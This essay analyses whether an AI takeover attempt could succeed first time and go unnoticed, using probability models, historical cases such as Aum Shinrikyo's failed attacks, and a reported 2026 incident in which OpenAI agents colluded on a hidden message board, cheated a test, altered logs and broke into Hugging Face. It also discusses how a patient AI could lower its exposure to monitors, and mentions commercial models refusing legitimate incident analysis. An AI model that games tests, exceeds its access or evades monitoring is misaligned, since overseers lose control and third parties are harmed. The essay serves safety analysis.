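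But the scientists had tested almost everything short of the explosion. They had fired the gun with ordinary uranium and measured how enriched uranium behaved as it came close to a chain reaction. Bomber crews had practised with dummy bombs, much as the SEALs later practised in a mock compound. The scientists had also planned a gun-type bomb that used plutonium, but they gave it up before anyone had built one, because measurements in 1944 showed that plutonium from a reactor would start reacting too early and ruin the explosion.

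The uranium bomb also had a wide margin for error. It destroyed a city even though less than 2% of its uranium took part in the reaction. Falcon 1 had no such margin, because a rocket that reaches only 98% of orbital speed falls back to Earth, and rockets have to be so light that engineers can't make every part much stronger than it needs to be.

So a first attempt has a good chance of succeeding if people understand the physics, can test each part under realistic conditions, and don't need everything to go well. Some of an AI's plans would meet these conditions better than others. It can copy a program and practise breaking into it in private, much as the bomb's designers test-fired the gun with ordinary uranium. Persuading a data centre manager to ignore a government order is harder to rehearse because, as with separating two stages of a rocket, nobody can reproduce the conditions beforehand.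 The bomb's designers also had thousands of colleagues and a secret laboratory where failed tests got nobody into trouble.

### Failed steps that can be tried again

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working. If one failed step ruins the plan, as is roughly true for a rocket in flight, the plan succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Many plans are more forgiving. If the AI can try each failed step once more, a step defeats it only by failing twice, which happens one time in 400. The plan then succeeds about 95% of the time. But a failure might also expose the whole plan before the AI can try again. Let *p* be the chance that a step works and *x* the chance that a failure exposes the plan. The AI gets past a step with probability

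*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)*p*

The first term is success on the first try, and the second is an unexposed failure followed by success. Raising this to the 20th power gives the chance that the whole plan succeeds:

| If a step fails | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The plan is over | 36% |
| The AI can retry once, and failures never expose it | 95% |
| The AI can retry once, and each failure has a 10% chance of exposing it | 86% |
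| The AI can retry once, and each failure has a 90% chance of exposing it | 40% |

The AI is equally competent in every row, so it makes its first mistake just as early and just as often. But its chance of success varies from 36% to 95%, depending on the consequences of a mistake. People's chance of discovering the plan also varies, from about 10% when *x* is 10% to about 60% when *x* is 90%.

If the AI can keep retrying each step until it succeeds or is exposed, the risk at each step is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the chance that a failure exposes the AI. With a 5% failure rate and a 10% chance of exposure per failure, a 20-step plan succeeds 90% of the time. Doubling the failure rate lowers this to 80%, and doubling the chance of exposure lowers it to 81%. The chance of exposure therefore matters about as much as the failure rate. If retries are limited, the failure rate matters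 somewhat more, because the AI can also run out of tries.

The optimists' argument is mostly about how often steps fail, because ignorance makes failure more likely. But an ignorant AI whose failures went unnoticed and set it back little could do better than a well-informed one whose every mistake brought in the police. Claude Mythos 5 failed repeatedly to get a phone number or money during its break-in, and none of those failures stopped it. The agents Drücke and Eriksen, by contrast, were arrested after one awkward conversation, when they asked at a Scottish railway station where they were.

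The chance of exposure will also differ from step to step. If a plan consisted of 19 harmless steps and one request to a suspicious banker, the risk of exposure would depend almost entirely on the banker.

### Steps that fail together

The steps of a real plan aren't independent. Many of them may depend on the same fact, such as whether anyone is reading the AI's logs. In the extreme case where all 20 steps depend only on one assumption that is 95% likely to be true, the plan succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 36% if each step had an independent 95% chance of success.

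Differences between planners have a similar effect. Suppose half of all AIs get each step right 99% of the time and the other half only 91% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the first group completes the 20-step plan 82% of the time and the second 15%, for an overall rate of 48%. Similar differences between rocket makers may partly explain why about half of their first flights succeed even though a rocket has thousands of parts that can fail, since some makers are very careful about every part.

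Correlation can hurt the AI as well, because it makes retries less useful. A second try may work if a step failed through bad luck, but the same step will probably fail again if the AI was wrong about something. If half of all failures come from such mistaken beliefs, the AI's chance of finishing the plan with one retry per step falls from 95% to 59%, even with no risk of exposure. To recover from such a failure, the AI has to work out what it was wrong about, as SpaceX did after each crash.

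Knowledge gaps do the most damage here because they produce failures that trying again won't fix, and the AI may need several failures to find the cause. Its opponents may learn from the same failures. A bank that has caught one false document will look harder at the next, so the chance of exposure can rise when the AI needs more attempts.

### How often AI agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do on the company's own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the agents completed these shares of their tasks without human help:

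| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Over seven months, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. The October success rate should then have fallen from 46% on the shorter tasks to about 21% on the longer ones, but it fell only to 35%. In March, the success rate on the longer tasks was 13%, while the same rule gives about 5%. So the independent-steps calculation is too pessimistic, at least for these long tasks.

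One likely reason is that the agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A long task of a kind they do well can be easier for them than a short task of another kind. A takeover plan would require more than one kind of work. If it required one task at each of these success rates, and the results were independent, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time.

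METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a different measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes on METR's software tasks, a figure that is long out of date. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

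AI systems already succeed at the first attempt in some areas. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into an unfamiliar simulated company network in every completed run.

None of these figures includes a penalty for getting caught. An OpenAI agent that gets stuck can ask a researcher for help, and a model in an undefended simulated network can make any number of mistakes. The figures are closer to the row of the table where failures never expose the AI than to the row where they usually do.

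### What the records leave out

Officers who think a coup has no chance mostly don't attempt one, so a success rate of 50% partly reflects how good the odds have to be before anyone tries. A patient AI might wait for better odds, while one about to be replaced might accept much worse ones.

These records also use a looser standard of success than a takeover would require. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, but a takeover has to be permanent. If an AI seized power as often as coup plotters do, about half the time, and then had a 50% chance of keeping it, its overall chance of success would be about 25%.

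People also disagree about whether a launch failed. Isar's chief executive called his company's first flight "a great success" after the rocket flew for about 30 seconds and exploded in the sea. Seradata counts the first flight of Ariane 6 as a failure, although the rocket reached orbit and released several satellites. An AI's plan could also partly fail, for example if the AI lost its bank account but kept what it had learned about the bank.

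The records also include failures of every kind, while the optimists' argument depends on failures caused by ignorance. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he couldn't get enough support from the army. The data don't show whether he misjudged the officers or knew his chances were poor and had no better option.

All three datasets leave out attempts that nobody noticed, which is their most serious gap. A rocket launch is hard to miss, but a failed poisoning or a coup plot abandoned after one meeting may go unnoticed. Including such cases would lower the success rates for coups and assassinations. It would also show that some attempts fail without alerting anyone, which a list of reported failures cannot show.

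## Whether a failed attempt would be noticed

A few failed attempts that nobody recognized at the time came to light later because the people behind them talked. In the 1980s and 1990s, two religious groups, one in Oregon and one in Japan, secretly attacked people nearby. Officials investigated and settled on an innocent explanation. People also have to trace a failure to its source and understand it in time, and these cases show that they may fail to do so even when hundreds of them notice something. In July 2026, an intrusion by OpenAI's models similarly tested whether AI companies could do this.

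### The smell in Kameido

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end and eventually decided that his followers should hasten the end. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the trigger seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won only a handful of votes. That year, members drove trucks around releasing what they hoped was a deadly poison. Their targets included two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice the attacks.

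People did notice the attack at Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, three years later. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi et al., 2004) gives a day-by-day account. On June 29, 1993, five residents complained to the local environmental health office about a foul smell, which officials traced to Aum's eight-storey headquarters. The office received 41 complaints the next day, some of them about nausea and vomiting. Officials asked to inspect the building, but Aum refused. The officials took air samples outside and found no obvious danger to health.

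On July 1 there were 118 complaints. Neighbours reported loud noises and a mist coming from the roof. Officials photographed the mist, collected some of the fluid that had run down the side of the building, and refrigerated it to test later. Residents were so angry that Asahara agreed the next morning to stop and move out. When officials inspected the building on July 16, they found black stains on the walls and no equipment.

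Aum had been trying to start an anthrax epidemic. Its members believed this would set off a world war and leave Asahara ruling the world. Among other mistakes, they had used a harmless strain, and a 1999 survey of local doctors found no sign that anyone had caught the disease. Most people forgot about the smell until police investigated Aum in 1995 for a different attack. The public learned of the anthrax attempt on May 23, 1996, almost three years after the first complaint, and scientists tested the refrigerated sample only in 1999.

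People noticed the smell immediately and soon traced it to the right building, but they didn't understand what was causing it. Officials didn't suspect that Aum was making biological weapons, so nobody checked the sample for germs. The residents' symptoms weren't typical of anthrax either. Police suspected Aum of abducting people but lacked strong evidence. The complaints had also gone to an office that deals with bad smells, and for that office the problem was solved when Aum left and the smell stopped.

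The attack went undetected partly because it failed. If it had worked, people would have gone to hospital with a rare disease that Japanese doctors have to report. Instead, according to Science News' *Cult Anthrax*, nobody noticed anything worse than an annoying smell. A plan that fails completely may therefore provide no warning.

The officials' conclusion was reasonable given what they knew. Suppose an attack causes one in 100,000 smell complaints, and that a mist from the roof and a refusal to let anyone in are together 1,000 times as likely during an attack as during an ordinary nuisance. The chance of an attack would still be only about 1%, but that is high enough to justify testing a sample that is already in the refrigerator. A $1,000 test would be worth doing if discovering a real attack would save more than $100,000.

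Counting Kameido and the targets of 1990, Aum made at least seven biological attacks that nobody recognized. If each had had an independent 20% chance of being recognized, the chance of missing all seven would have been about 21% (0.8⁷). But nobody in Japan was looking for biological attacks by a religious group, so the chances weren't independent, and repeated failures made detection less likely than this calculation implies. By contrast, the British public in 1940 was looking for spies, and reported people for behavior much less suspicious than Aum's.

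### Whether recognition would have saved the subway

Aum learned from its failures mainly that it could get away with them. Bleek writes that the failures didn't discourage Aum and that the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes made it bolder. Asahara explained the failures by deciding that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Aum had also been working on chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones.

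On June 27, 1994, Aum released the nerve gas sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, reports that the attack killed eight people and injured 140. On March 20, 1995, Aum used sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800. A 14th victim died in 2020.

If police had understood Kameido in 1993, they would probably have had a good chance of preventing both attacks. The best evidence comes from 1990, when they arrested three of Aum's leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police didn't know Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on that land. But Aum expected a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities, and it didn't revive the biological programme until 1992. If arrests for an unrelated fraud could disrupt Aum's weapons work this much,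 a serious investigation of the Kameido building could have disrupted it much more.

A test of the sample might have reassured officials at first, because the strain was harmless. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for spraying it over a neighbourhood, so the police would at least have had reason to ask questions.

Understanding what Aum was doing wasn't enough to stop it, however. The Japan Times (2025) quotes Takashi Kakimi, who took charge of the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau in September 1993, as saying that at that time "we did not recognize the group as a dangerous organization". Cult Education Institute's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* reports that on November 16, 1994, a police laboratory identified a breakdown product of sarin in soil from around an Aum facility. The newspaper Yomiuri ran a front-page story on the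 discovery of sarin residue on New Year's Day 1995, according to FCCJ, the magazine of Japan's foreign press club. The police still hadn't raided Aum's main site when the group attacked the subway in March. Kakimi later said he felt responsible for "our indecision".

People involved still disagree about whether the police could have stopped the subway attack. In ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, a lawyer for the victims says they could have, and blames a botched investigation that failed to connect Aum with its earlier crimes. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* quotes an officer who says nobody could have foreseen the attack, which Aum carried out because it had learned that the police were about to raid it. Six Aum followers worked for the Tokyo police, so one of them may have warned the group.

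The officer's account is a reason to act earlier, not evidence that acting was pointless. Fear of a raid led Aum to destroy its facilities in 1990, but by 1995 it had a working weapon, and the same fear led Aum to use it. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down might react in either way. People who recognize a plot while the plotter is still weak have more room for error in their response.

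### Food poisoning in Oregon

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, got food poisoning. Most had eaten from restaurant salad bars. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in the same county, had contaminated food at ten restaurants. This was a trial run for election day in November, when they hoped to make enough voters ill for their own candidates to win control of the county.

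Unlike the attack at Kameido, the trial run harmed people, although nobody died. State and federal health investigators studied the outbreak closely and traced it to the salad bars. They considered sabotage but thought it unlikely because nobody had claimed responsibility, they knew of no similar case, and investigators often fail to find the original source of an ordinary outbreak. They suggested that restaurant workers had spread the infection through poor hygiene.

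Some local people suspected the commune from the start, and in February 1985 Congressman James Weaver accused it in a speech to the House of Representatives. But investigators didn't establish that the poisoning was deliberate until the autumn. By then Rajneesh had fallen out with his closest aides and publicly accused them of several crimes. Investigators who searched the commune's laboratory found bacteria that matched those from the outbreak.

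So even hundreds of victims and a competent investigation may not be enough to reveal an attack. Illness from a salad bar has a familiar explanation, as does a strange action by an AI agent. The investigators also looked for a motive for poisoning strangers, but the real one depended on an election that hadn't happened yet. The results of an attacker's test are hard to interpret when the plan it belongs to is still in the future.

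The mistake did less damage than the one at Kameido, because the commune gave up its election plan. The group's members had also attracted a great deal of attention in other ways, so they were already under some suspicion.

The Aum and Oregon cases can't show how often people miss failed attacks, since they are famous partly because officials missed them. They became known because Aum's members confessed after their arrest and the Oregon group broke up in a quarrel. An AI's failures might not come out this way, since copies of a model might not quarrel. But unlike most human plotters, the copies often write down what they are thinking, and those records could reveal a failed attempt.

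### Five days in July

Such written records are a large part of why so much is known about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. At the time, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult computer security problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out much of what happened and when people understood it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows what the victim knew before OpenAI came forward. The main dates are these:

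| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people understood |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note for other agents | Apparently nothing |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The people who dealt with the problem in July didn't know how significant this was |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team responded after the agents caused an outage | It made repairs but missed the wider danger |
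| July 9 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | An AI agent had done it, but nobody knew whose |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI was worried about its own data |
| July 19 | A security alert went off at OpenAI | Something unusual was happening on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI investigated further | Its own models had broken into Hugging Face |
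| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | The source was now public |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

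Hugging Face did better at noticing the intrusion. It uses language models to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the agents' activity, which its team stopped on its systems. The agents had spread through those systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face said afterwards that it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day. This suggests a person could have learned of the intrusion sooner.

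Hugging Face also recognized that an AI was at work, partly because security experts had been predicting such attacks. But the experts mostly expected criminals to use AI as a tool. In its announcement, Hugging Face referred to "the attacker" and considered whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into helping or used a freely available one. It didn't consider that an AI company might have lost control of a test. So Hugging Face had noticed the failure and traced it to an AI within days, but didn't yet understand that no person had ordered the attack.

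### Thousands of failures that didn't matter

Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13, including about two and a half days inside its own systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. The agents still got in because they could replace a failed approach almost immediately.

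If 10,000 of the actions failed before anyone stepped in, the average failure had roughly a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the agents. A risk that small would hardly affect a plan with 20 steps and one retry per step. But the failures added up, since Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by combining many signals. The agents took about 160 actions an hour, which produced a lot of signals. A patient AI that took 100 actions in a year would give a security team much less to combine.

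The agents were cautious in one respect. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Forlini that the agent issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. This is a form of probing, because it shows what a command would do without carrying it out. It also makes a failure less visible. If an agent really deletes a database, somebody will complain within minutes, but a simulated deletion leaves only a line in a log.

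The agents weren't seeking power. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board. Within four hours they worked out how to cheat on any of the problems, then spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

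Some agents strayed from the test and began collecting access and information that might help the group. This looks a little like instrumental convergence, but it grew out of an attempt to score better, and there is no sign that the agents wanted to keep control of anything afterwards. The intrusion is therefore useful evidence about whether people notice what AIs do, but it is not an example of a failed takeover.

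The agents also didn't know that OpenAI's scoring program wouldn't check how they had found their answers. They believed it would, because the public version of the test does. Many agents already had answers that the program would have accepted, so attacking Hugging Face did nothing for their scores. This mistake didn't expose them, and contrary to the optimists' argument that ignorance would stop a dangerous plan, it was a large part of the reason they attacked another company.

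### How much comfort the records offer

One reason for optimism is that people caught the intrusion within days, even though it was the first of its kind. Hugging Face had good enough records to reconstruct most of what had happened, and its AI tools did in hours what would normally have taken days. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and investigators of Aum never had anything comparable.

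OpenAI also had automatic monitors that would probably have caught the agents. It already used them to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company has since made such monitoring compulsory for all tests of models this capable that can use tools. The mistake was easy to correct because OpenAI already had a way to see what the models were doing.

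The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, which makes it an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour would be. The misbehaviour would also have been easy to detect because the agents wrote out their intentions without trying to hide them from people. The agents did alter some records of their actions, but mainly to fool the scoring program.

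The weeks before the intrusion give less reason for optimism. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks that the models had begun to work together on cheating. According to OpenAI's later account, one team did see some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. OpenAI connected its models with the break-in ten weeks after the first message. Kameido's officials had a sample in a refrigerator and an OpenAI team had seen the warning signs, but in both cases the evidence didn't reach anyone who would have known what to do with it.

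OpenAI's security team also recognized the source only after the activity at Hugging Face was over. The agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network on July 19, so the company did interrupt their activity there. But eleven days had passed since the break-in began, and a power-seeking AI could have used that time to do much more than look for test answers. Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems earlier in the year, and nobody noticed for months.

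Some of the agents at OpenAI objected to what the others were doing. One called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. A security alert, rather than these objections, led OpenAI to the agents. Developers could make such objections more useful by giving agents an easy way to report each other and training them to use it.

Better monitoring would also face the problem the officials at Kameido had, because most strange events are harmless. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, its staff would have to deal with 1,000 false alarms a day. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If each of the 1,000 false alarms took half an hour to check, the company would need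 more than 60 people working eight-hour days.

A company would probably give most of the work of checking alerts to another AI. This could be effective, but if that AI were a copy of the one causing the alerts, the two might share blind spots or even goals. Hugging Face avoided this problem partly by accident. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.
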